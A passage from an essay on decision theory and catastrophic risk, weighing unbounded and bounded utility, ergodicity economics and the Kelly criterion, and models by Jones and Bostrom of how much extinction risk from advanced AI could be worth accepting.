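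The result in this example depends heavily on the utility curve. If utility is the square root of consumption, the same catastrophe lowers expected utility by less than half a percent. Chanel and Chichilnisky cite a paper by Buchholz and Schymura that presents this as a dilemma. If utility has no lower limit, catastrophes dominate the decision, and if it has one, the agent is implausibly tolerant of risk and catastrophes hardly matter. Weitzman later suggested cutting off the extreme tail or capping utility, but admitted that the results then depend on subjective choices about where to do so.

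In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) cite a finding that deaths in past pandemics follow a distribution so heavy-tailed that its mean appears to be infinite. They conclude that forecasts of the average are useless and that governments should act early, much as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off. But a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are, so the expected number of deaths is finite, even if it is very hard to estimate. To get an infinite expected loss, we have to add something else, such as a future whose value has no upper limit.

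### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that a future whose value has no upper limit creates an even worse problem, because its expected value may not exist even though every possible future in his argument has a finite value. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that people should rank options by expected value.

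The Pasadena game is a gamble with no expected value. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with ever larger gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but to about 1.04 if we take two gains for every loss, and other orders give any total we like. The outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so none of these totals is the game's expected value. Any larger gamble that includes some chance of playing the game also has no expected value.

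To answer the objection that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, Wilkinson offers a more realistic model of the distant future. In this model, humanity spreads into groups so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each group sometimes settles a new place and sometimes dies out, and settling is at least as likely as dying out. Nobody knows whether life in these groups will be good or bad on average.

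He approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game. For values far from zero, the chance of a total value beyond a given size falls only in proportion to one over the square root of that size. A future four times as large is therefore half as likely, so each fourfold step up contributes twice as much to the expected value as the last. The good futures alone would give an expected value of plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the overall expected value is undefined.

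This has absurd consequences if we compare options by expected value alone. We could not say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, even if it changed nothing else about the future, or even that two identical prospects are equally good. Wilkinson's example is a choice between two breakfast cereals, with no evidence that they would affect the distant future differently.

One could object that endless growth is probably impossible, or that a physical disaster could destroy all the groups at once. Wilkinson answers that even a small chance that his model is right makes the whole expectation undefined.

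The Aquila game's particular shape arises only if groups settle new places exactly as fast as they die out. If they die out faster, the expected total is finite. If they settle faster, the model gives some chance of endless growth and so infinite value, a possibility Wilkinson sets aside. But uncertainty about the rates makes the expected total infinite again. If the rate of dying out exceeds the rate of settling by d per year, the expected total lifespan of a group and all its descendants is 1/d years. If d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%, that expected total is infinite.

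### Risk aversion or a new rule

A suitable utility curve can solve this problem too. The curve has to flatten for both very good and very bad futures, so that an agent is cautious about large gains but willing to gamble over large losses. Wilkinson uses a square root as an illustration, but it doesn't flatten quite enough. Every fourfold step contributes the same amount, so the sum still grows without limit. A cube root works for the Aquila game, and a utility with both an upper and a lower limit works for any gamble.

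He is reluctant to accept this solution because it would impose an attitude to risk on people who may not share it, just so that their options can be compared. He also thinks we should work out our attitude to risk from simple cases where our judgements are clear. These are fair objections to a utility curve chosen only to make the options comparable, but they are less troubling for an agent who has independent reasons for a limited utility, such as refusing to give up a sure rescue for a minute chance of saving an enormous number of people.

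Wilkinson's own solution, Invariant Value Theory, keeps expected value wherever it exists and extends it to other cases. In the stronger version, we list each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and match them by position, so that the median of one goes with the median of the other. We then leave out equally likely slices from the top and bottom, average the differences between the remaining matched outcomes, and find the number this average approaches as the slices shrink to zero.

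This gives the right answer about saving a child. If the rescue adds 1 to the value of every possible future, the difference is 1 at every position, so the average is 1 however thin the slices are. Two identical cereals differ by 0 at every position, so they are equally good. Earlier extensions of expected value also handle these cases, but they fail when the choice affects the chance of extinction, while Wilkinson's theory can still compare the options.

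But its verdicts about extinction are extreme. If the distant future is more likely to be very good than very bad, even the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction is infinitely better than any finite benefit to people now. Wilkinson accepts this and thinks anyone neutral about risk should too. So the infinite stakes that Taleb and colleagues assumed follow here from expected value and a small probability of growth without limit.

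But they offer much less support for caution. If the distant future is more likely to be very bad, the same theory makes *increasing* the risk of extinction infinitely better than any benefit to people now. A slight change of opinion about life in remote galaxies could therefore reverse what people should do today, however much they would have to sacrifice. This is a good reason to doubt that value should count without limit in a choice under risk, even if each additional life is as valuable as the last.

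## Does the ergodicity critique refute expected utility?

Some critics object to relying on expected values even when every probability and payoff is ordinary. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann argue that an expected value usually describes the average result across many imaginary gamblers, while a real gambler lives through one sequence of wins and losses and may fare quite differently. Peters founded a research programme on this idea, called ergodicity economics.

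### A coin with two growth rates

The ergodicity critique's standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. A player starts with $1, and each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

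| Rounds | Mean wealth | Typical (median) wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.10 | $0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | $1.63 | $0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | $131.50 | half a cent | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $1.5 × 10²¹ | about $1.3 × 10⁻²³ | about 1 in 7,000 |

A few extremely lucky players keep the mean high. After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from players who got at least 71 heads, which happens to about one player in 62,000.

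The mean is an ensemble average, the average over many parallel copies of a process at one moment. A time average follows a single copy over a long time. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the ensemble average matters to someone who belongs to a large group that shares its money. Ergodicity Economics, the programme's website, also discusses players who pool their resources. If two players toss separate coins and divide their total wealth equally after every round, the typical loss falls to about 0.2% a round. With three players, it becomes a gain of about 1.6%.

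### Where the logarithm comes from

Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its time average converges to that value with probability 1. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because its expected value keeps growing. The same would be true if the player won 50 cents or lost 40 cents on each toss, regardless of her wealth. But in that additive game, the *change* in wealth per toss is ergodic, because its expected value is always 5 cents and its time average converges to 5 cents.

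In the multiplicative game, changes in wealth are not ergodic either, because a richer player wins and loses more. If the factors in T rounds are r₁, r₂, …, r_T, her final wealth is

W_T = W₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln W_T = ln W₀ + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T.

The terms ln r are independent and have the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers the average change in ln W per round converges to ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9, or about −0.053. This corresponds to the typical loss of about 5%.

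Only the logarithm works for every multiplicative gamble, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor or adding a constant. We need an increasing function v whose change v(rW) − v(W) depends only on the factor r and not on the player's current wealth W. Setting W to 1 shows that this change must equal v(r) − v(1). So v(x) − v(1) turns products into sums, and the only increasing functions that do this are positive multiples of the logarithm.

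Peters and Gell-Mann propose that a rational person maximizes the time-average growth of her wealth. In an additive game, that means maximizing the expected change in wealth, and in a multiplicative one, the expected change in its logarithm. The second rule leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Bernoulli also used a logarithm for the utility of money, though he thought a square root would also work well. Peters and Gell-Mann derive the logarithm from the way the player's wealth grows, not from psychology.

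### How much to stake

A player who can hold some money back can turn the same coin into a good investment. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each round, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Her long-run growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f),

which is highest when f is a quarter.

| Share staked each round | Growth of mean wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
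|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |

Choosing the share that maximizes long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A player who follows it for long enough will almost surely end up ahead of anyone who always stakes a different share. Someone who instead maximizes expected wealth stakes everything in every round and almost surely loses nearly all of it.

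This is a serious objection to maximizing expected *wealth*, but expected-utility theory doesn't require that. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth follows the Kelly criterion exactly. Even the agent with square-root utility refuses to stake everything, though only narrowly, because each round would multiply her expected utility by 0.9997.

### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

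Peters and Gell-Mann make the stronger claim that an expected value is informative only if there is an ensemble to average over or the system is ergodic. This would rule out expected utility for a single player in most games. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility." For example, an agent whose utility equals her wealth accepts the coin game every time, and her utility almost surely shrinks towards zero.

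In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected-utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and one person can use it for a single decision. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, and often no outcome has exactly that utility. Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern don't mention averages over people or over time in their arguments.

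This reply is correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an expected utility describes an agent's preferences before the result is known, but in their slogan, Peters and Adamou treat utility as something she is trying to accumulate. Like the treble-or-nothing game, the coin gives us reason to doubt that anyone's utility is linear in money, without giving us reason to doubt expected-utility maximization.

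Doctor and colleagues also argue that maximizing growth is a bad way to choose when there are only a few rounds. In their example, a person starts with $10,000 and plays three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 each round, so it is certain to leave a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies the money by 10 with a probability of 99.99% each round and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. It leaves $10 million with a probability of about 99.97%, and otherwise practically nothing. Measured in powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round, and B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. Maximizing growth therefore means choosing A, although almost everyone would choose B.

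A defender of growth could answer that three rounds are too few. Over 100,000 rounds, B would do worse than A with a probability of about 99.95%. But then the rule needs a long series to justify it, and we can construct examples where that series must be as long as we like. The example also counts against an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility, who would choose A too. She can avoid this by adopting another utility function, such as one with a lower limit, but someone who derives the logarithm from the way wealth grows cannot.

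### Merton and Samuelson on long horizons

In 1974, the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson rejected the idea that a long enough horizon would make every sensible investor maximize growth, whatever her utility function. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) quotes their remark that the law of large numbers had "independently tempted various writers" to hope that the logarithm could replace all other utility functions.

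Toda's portfolio problem shows why it can't. An investor puts a share θ of her money in a risky fund with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe one with return r. Her wealth grows in the long run at the rate

r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ².

For the most common family of utility functions, maximizing expected utility amounts to maximizing

r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²,

where γ is her relative risk aversion. It is 0 if utility is linear in wealth, ½ for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The best share is (μ − r)/σ² for growth and (μ − r)/(γσ²) for expected utility, so the two approaches agree when γ is 1. If the risky fund returns five percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, maximizing growth means borrowing to invest 125% of one's wealth. An investor with a γ of 3 would invest about 42%.

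The investment period does not appear in either formula, so the two investors' choices stay different however long they invest. With the coin, for example, an agent with the square-root curve does best to stake half her wealth in each round, however many rounds remain. Her typical wealth then never grows, and after 1,000 rounds she has about a 96% chance of being behind someone who stakes a quarter. She accepts this because the remaining 4% includes some very large fortunes. She is not aiming to be almost certain of beating a rival, and Samuelson had already shown that always picking the option more likely to come out ahead can produce circular preferences.

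Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. He asks how someone should save and invest over three periods of life, with an uncertain income and spending in each, and says the programme has no answer. Doctor and colleagues point out that people care about what they can spend along the way, for example while raising children, as well as about their final wealth. These are real gaps, but "pseudoscience" seems too harsh, since Toda himself describes the growth-maximizing portfolio as a testable implication.

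Peters and Adamou have since extended the theory beyond purely additive and purely multiplicative games. They look for an increasing function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and show that a growth-maximizer behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who uses that function as her utility. They also give the conditions under which such a function exists. They see an advantage in deriving the function from a person's circumstances, because expected-utility theory does not say where a utility function should come from. But then everyone in the same circumstances should take the same risks, and it is hard to see why a cautious investor makes a mistake by holding fewer shares than a bold one.

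In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) conclude that ergodicity economics is the older theory of growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They hold that growth maximization is always incompatible with expected-utility theory and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) argue that this criticism rests on a theoretical misunderstanding and cite experiments in which ergodicity economics predicted choices better. Ford and Kay (2024) responded that Hulme and colleagues had misread them and left their criticism unanswered.

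The two sides can agree that some of their verdicts coincide and still disagree about whether the two approaches are compatible. A growth-maximizer offered a single toss that turns $1 into $1.50 or $0.60 accepts it if later tosses will add or subtract fixed sums, and refuses it if they will multiply her wealth. An expected-utility maximizer with a fixed utility for final wealth can also take later tosses into account, but if there are none, her utility function determines a single answer.

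A person can reject ergodicity economics without accepting expected utility. In *Ergodicity*, Kay argues that the standard theory works only in "small worlds", such as casinos, where people know all the possible outcomes. Business and political decisions are often unique and poorly defined, and he thinks a sensible person will not act on made-up probabilities for them. He would rather study what good decision-makers do. That is useful advice for running a bank, but nobody has yet permanently fixed an AI system's values, so there are no good examples to study.

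### The Copenhagen experiment

Ergodicity economics predicts that people are more cautious when gambles multiply their wealth than when they add to it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this at a hospital in Copenhagen. They recruited 20 people but excluded two, one who fell asleep and one who failed to learn the task.

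Each of the remaining 18 took part on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. Lying in a brain scanner, they first watched images that changed this sum and learned what each image did. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner. On the other they multiplied the participant's wealth by factors from about a half to about two. The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, without seeing the results. Each gamble had two possible images, with equal chances. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten outcomes at random and applied them to the participant's money.

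In 25 of the 312 choices, an agent with linear utility would have chosen differently from one with logarithmic utility. In those choices, participants took the logarithmic agent's option 49% of the time on the additive day and 72% of the time on the multiplicative day. Using all the choices, Meder and colleagues estimated relative risk aversion at about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, where the theory predicts 0 and 1. Relative risk aversion was higher on the multiplicative day for all 18 participants, by an average of 1.001.

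The match is remarkably close, but the 25 revealing choices support only half of it, because on the additive day participants picked the linear agent's option about as often as they would have by chance. The sample is small, and Meder and colleagues make no formal claim about other people or other tasks. They wanted several research centres to repeat the experiment, and at the time reported one partial replication, which tested only how well people could tell the images apart. Hulme and colleagues later described recent laboratory experiments as successful, and Peters and Adamou call the recent evidence for such shifts robust in the 2026 version of their paper.

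Doctor and colleagues object that participants received only the final sum, so a test of expected utility should have looked at how each choice affected that sum. Meder and colleagues instead treated every choice as if it were the only one and its result were paid out at once. Doctor and colleagues add that people find it harder to work out the effect of repeated multiplication, and that people tend to be more cautious when they don't know the odds. This could explain at least part of the increase without any concern for long-run growth. They also note that economists have long known that people often violate expected utility, so another violation would not be surprising.

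Even a perfect replication would reveal little about a lock-in choice. It would show how people adapt to a long series of monetary gambles, and people can adapt sensibly to a series without having a good rule for a gamble they face only once.

### A choice with no next round

Peters and Gell-Mann call the idea of a one-shot gamble "ill-conceived" because any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. For example, someone who has lost her house cannot bet it again. They mention one exception, a bet on a coin toss after which the player dies, and write that their methods "are not developed for such a-typical cases."

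Fixing an AI system's values differs from that bet in that life may go on afterwards, but their methods still don't apply. Suppose that fixing the values has a 90% chance of making the value of the future grow by 2% a year for ever, and a 10% chance of making it shrink by 2% a year for ever. A safe alternative would make it grow by 1% a year for certain. Each possible future has a clear time average. But the average over both possible results of fixing the values is 1.6% a year, and no future will ever approach that rate, however long it lasts. The draw that decides which future people get happens only once, and time averages out only the luck that comes after it.

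Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, we choose the process whose probability of being ahead of its rival approaches 1 over time. Here the chance that fixing the values comes out ahead rises to 90% and stays there, so neither option meets the criterion. Their theory also requires the long-run growth rate to equal its expected value and not to depend on where the process started. It therefore excludes lock-ins, which make everything afterwards depend on where they started.

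Ruin creates a further problem, because losing everything means a growth factor of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. This makes sense for a gambler who plays forever, since she will eventually lose everything if each round carries the same chance of ruin. But the calculation gives the same result for a single round. In the running AI case, fixing the values has a 10% chance of a future worth 0, so its expected logarithm is minus infinity and the criterion favours the safe future worth 85. It would do so however small the chance of failure, as long as the safe future had any positive value.

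When both options carry some chance of ruin, both score minus infinity, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a 50% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Similarly, we couldn't rank the options for dealing with an asteroid when we treated ruin as infinitely bad. We could add a rule to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but the argument about long-run growth doesn't support that rule for a single choice.

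The answer also depends heavily on how close the bad outcome's value is to 0. An agent who maximized the expected logarithm of value would fix the values if failure left a future worth 25, but would take the safe 85 if failure left one worth 15. The turning point is about 20. She may have good reasons for being this cautious, but they have to come from her attitude to the future's value, because the choice is not repeated.

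### Ergodicity and longtermism

*Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to apply the critique to humanity's long-term future. Longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal, often compare projects by their expected value. The post warns that this could lead them to repeatedly accept wagers that would either double the world's happiness or destroy the world. In a simulation of 500 worlds, each with a 10% chance of destruction per round, the last surviving world ended after 59 rounds.

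The post proposes using expected value for single choices and for choices whose results add up, but growth over time when results multiply and the choice recurs. One example is funding laboratories that collect or create dangerous viruses so that others can develop vaccines in advance. Each grant might look good in expectation, but a long series could make a catastrophic leak likely. The author hopes this approach would let longtermists refuse such risks without valuing additional lives any less.

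One commenter answered that the ergodicity critique is only an argument against risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person should be glad to play even a game that almost always ends in ruin, because the rare successes are so large. A risk-averse person can use a concave utility function. People can also limit how often they take a risk. Someone offered a 99% chance of multiplying her money by 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing it all might sensibly accept once or twice and then stop.

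Another commenter, evidently Ford, pointed out that any finite series of gambles can be offered as a single gamble. Two rounds of Peters and Gell-Mann's coin have the same results as one bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. Under the post's proposal, a person would refuse the two rounds, judging them by their growth, but accept the single bet, judging it by its expected value, a gain of 10.25%. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about her final wealth gives the same answer both times, because she faces the same chances of the same final sums.

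Ford also asked what counts as ruin. A gambler with a real advantage over a casino might run out of cash early in the evening and, unable to borrow, have to stop. She is in an absorbing state for that evening, but that doesn't mean she needs a new theory of choice. And if any chance of ruin calls for special treatment, the possibility of an asteroid strike would either take priority over everything else or leave people unable to make decisions.

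The post's author admits that "the singular instance remains a challenge for utilitarianism", and a lock-in is such an instance. Under the proposal, if we classify the AI case as a single choice, we should use expected value and fix the values, since 90 is more than 85. If we classify it as a problem of ruin, we should take the safe future. The coin example does not help us choose between these classifications, because its case for caution depends on repeated tosses.

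## How much risk of catastrophe would an expected-utility maximizer accept?

Expected-utility theory sets no general limit on how large a risk of catastrophe an agent may take, because it does not specify her utility function.

### A wager on the world

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in Bentham's tradition, and said he felt "very strongly" that such a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

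Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that if the second Earth were in our own universe, humanity might eventually have settled it anyway, so gaining it now would not double the value of the future. When Cowen set this aside, Bankman-Fried still did not refuse the bet. Cowen suggested that repeated play would leave nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

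Suppose the world is worth 1 today and utility equals value. Each round multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it to about 1.22. The chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, in which case the world is worth 1,024. An agent whose utility is the square root of value refuses even the first round, because accepting gives her an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, while refusing gives her 1. She would want at least a 71% chance of success.

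As in the treble-or-nothing game, the agent with linear utility always prefers another round, even though endless play would almost surely destroy the world. A gambler following the Kelly criterion would stake only 2% of her money at these odds, but every round of Cowen's game puts the whole world at stake.

### The acceptable risk

If we give catastrophe a utility of 0, an agent should accept a one-off risk of catastrophe d as long as

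(1 − d) × u(success) ≥ u(status quo).

The largest risk she will accept is therefore 1 − u(status quo) ÷ u(success). In the running AI case, the safe outcome of 85 replaces the status quo. The limit is then 15% for the agent with linear utility and about 8% for the one with the square-root curve, so only the agent with linear utility would accept a 10% risk.

Now suppose that success would multiply everyone's consumption, c, which is 1 today. The table shows the largest acceptable risk for three utility functions.

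| Utility function | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Billionfold gain | Limit as the gain grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999999% | 100% |
| 5 + ln c | 32% | 58% | 81% | 100% |
| 6 − 1/c | 15% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Both curved functions give today's world a utility of 5 and rise at the same rate at that point, so agents who use them agree about small improvements. They disagree about large ones because 6 − 1/c never exceeds 6. An agent with that function already has five sixths of her maximum utility, so no improvement can justify more than a 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe.

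A ceiling on utility makes an agent cautious only if present utility is already close to it. With the function 2 − 1/c, today's world has a utility of 1 and the ceiling is 2. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, the agent would accept a risk of up to 50% for a large enough prize. The constant, here 2, reflects how much better life today is than catastrophe, compared with what extra consumption could add.

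The difference is just as large when an agent can take small risks repeatedly. Suppose she can take as many gambles as she likes, each with a 99% chance of doubling consumption and a 1% chance of catastrophe. With utility 6 − 1/c, she stops after four gambles, at a total risk of about 4%. With 5 + ln c, she stops after 92, at a total risk of about 60%, and with linear utility she never stops.

### Growth against extinction

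Jones (2023) uses functions of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He sets the constants by assuming that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. Utility is then 6 + ln c if relative risk aversion is 1, and 7 − 1/c if it is 2.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures for illustration. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk to life then offsets a 10% gain in consumption. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. With a risk aversion of 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and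 a total risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, it is best to stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

If the annual risk were 2% instead, all three curves would imply not using the AI at all, because starting would be justified only if a year of life were worth less than five times a year's consumption. Poorer people might still want to use it. On the curve 7 − 1/c, for example, someone who consumes half the average would, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 times a year's consumption to them.

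In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest acceptable risk for different benefits.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
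| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With the function 7 − 1/c, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption could justify a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%, compared with staying at today's level for ever. But people would become much richer without AI too, and with Jones's discounting this halves the limit to the 7.1% in the middle row. With logarithmic utility or any less curved function, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that many economists prefer more strongly curved functions.

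He counts the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and gives later dates less weight. The curve applies to each person's consumption, but welfare rises in proportion to the number of people and the length of their lives. The last two columns differ so much because longer lives and avoiding extinction are the same kind of good, so an agent who would risk almost nothing for extra wealth will risk a great deal for longer lives.

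When Jones lowers the discount rate, giving the future more weight, the gap between the acceptable risks with and without lower mortality widens. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%.

The second result depends on the birth rate staying the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones replies with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans would then justify a risk of up to 50%. But longer lives also double the number of people alive at any time in this example. If the world could support only a fixed population and births fell to match, the total number of years lived would not increase, and longer lives would not justify any risk on this way of counting.

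### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches much higher figures by counting only people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about another 1,400 years. If d is the probability of catastrophe, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy when (1 − d) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any d below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

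This is the same condition as before, with utility equal to years of life. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people will die even if they never launch superintelligence. That is a fair point about the baseline, and it explains why the limit is so high, since a baseline of 40 years is a very small fraction of 1,400.

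Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, so he adds a concave utility for years of life, with a relative risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics. In the simple choice, this lowers the limit only to about 93%. The limit would fall further if utility had an upper bound. For example, if a person's utility for T more years were T ÷ (T + 40), the limit would be about 49%, still far above Jones's figures for extra wealth.

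Most of the paper is about when to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that year, and most of them would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3%, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and adds his concave utility, the two delays become 1.1 and 8.4 years.

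He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, and that his models do not imply any policy by themselves.

### Who is missing from the count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about beyond their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying soon for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss whether such consent is needed.

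A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that existing people care about humanity's future, and cited governments' plans to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today than on such projects, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it. Neither answer shows that living people are indifferent to extinction, and even a modest concern about it could change his results.

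Counting future people equally greatly reduces the acceptable risk. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives, or 8 × 10¹⁷ years of life if each lasts 80 years. An extra 1,360 years for each of eight billion existing people would total about 10¹³ years. If future people gained nothing from an early launch, the benefit to existing people would justify a risk of only about 1 in 70,000.

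*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) finds a smaller gap of the same kind. Taking a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one.

Bostrom and Jones both also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. By Bostrom's measure, killing 97% of people now would be acceptable if the other 3% could each live another 1,400 years, because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree, partly because some people would die so that others could live longer, whereas a shared risk gives everyone the same chance. But extinction is in one way worse than killing 97%, after which the survivors could rebuild. Jones admits that people who see extinction as worse than an equal number of expected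 deaths might want lower limits on risk than his.

### Is the thousandth life worth as much as the first?

Jones's agents are cautious because extra consumption adds less to their well-being the more they already have, as Bernoulli argued about money. They still count the thousandth life as much as the first, so this reasoning does not apply to Cowen's wager, where the prize is a second Earth full of people. To refuse the wager, an agent needs a utility function that is concave in value itself.

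An agent who refuses to stake the first Earth on a 51% chance of getting a second can still agree that the people on the second Earth matter just as much, and gladly create it if that required no sacrifice. The objection that she cares less about them confuses value with utility.

A better objection to concave utility concerns lives she cannot affect. Suppose her utility is the square root of the total value in the universe, which includes other civilisations, each as valuable as ours, that her choice will not affect. She refuses Cowen's wager if there are eleven of these civilisations but accepts it if there are twelve, because the utility curve is closer to a straight line at higher totals. It seems absurd that the number of inhabited planets in distant galaxies should decide whether she gambles with the Earth.

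She can avoid this with an exponential function such as u = −e^(−V), where V is total value and the Earth is worth 1. Adding a fixed amount of value elsewhere then multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, so her choices don't change. With this function she always refuses the wager, and she never accepts more than a 37% risk of losing the Earth, however large the prize. But the theory doesn't determine how steep her curve should be. With a much gentler curve, u = −e^(−V/50), she would accept the wager.

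### Tiny chances of vast gains

As in Carlsmith's rescue case, an agent whose utility has no upper limit will gamble on any chance of winning, however small, if the prize is large enough. To accept a one in a billion chance, an agent with linear utility requires a world more than a billion times as valuable as ours, and an agent with the square-root curve requires one more than 10¹⁸ times as valuable. A utility of 5 + ln c also has no upper limit, but an agent with this utility would require about 10²¹⁵ times today's consumption to accept even a 1% chance.

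Unbounded utility also allows gambles with no defined expected utility, like the Pasadena game. Bankman-Fried said on Conversations with Tyler that expected values work well for finite numbers, but that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinite utility and felt good about where they ended up.

Putting a ceiling on utility removes these temptations, but makes an agent nearly indifferent between outcomes close to the ceiling. With the function 6 − 1/c, applied now to the value of the future, a future worth 1,000 has a utility of 5.999 and one worth a million has 5.999999. She would choose the smaller future for certain if the larger one carried more than about a 1 in 6,000 risk of catastrophe. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, she gives up 99.9% of the good lives in the larger future to avoid that risk. This is close to following Maxipok, and someone who thinks every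 life matters equally will find it hard to accept.

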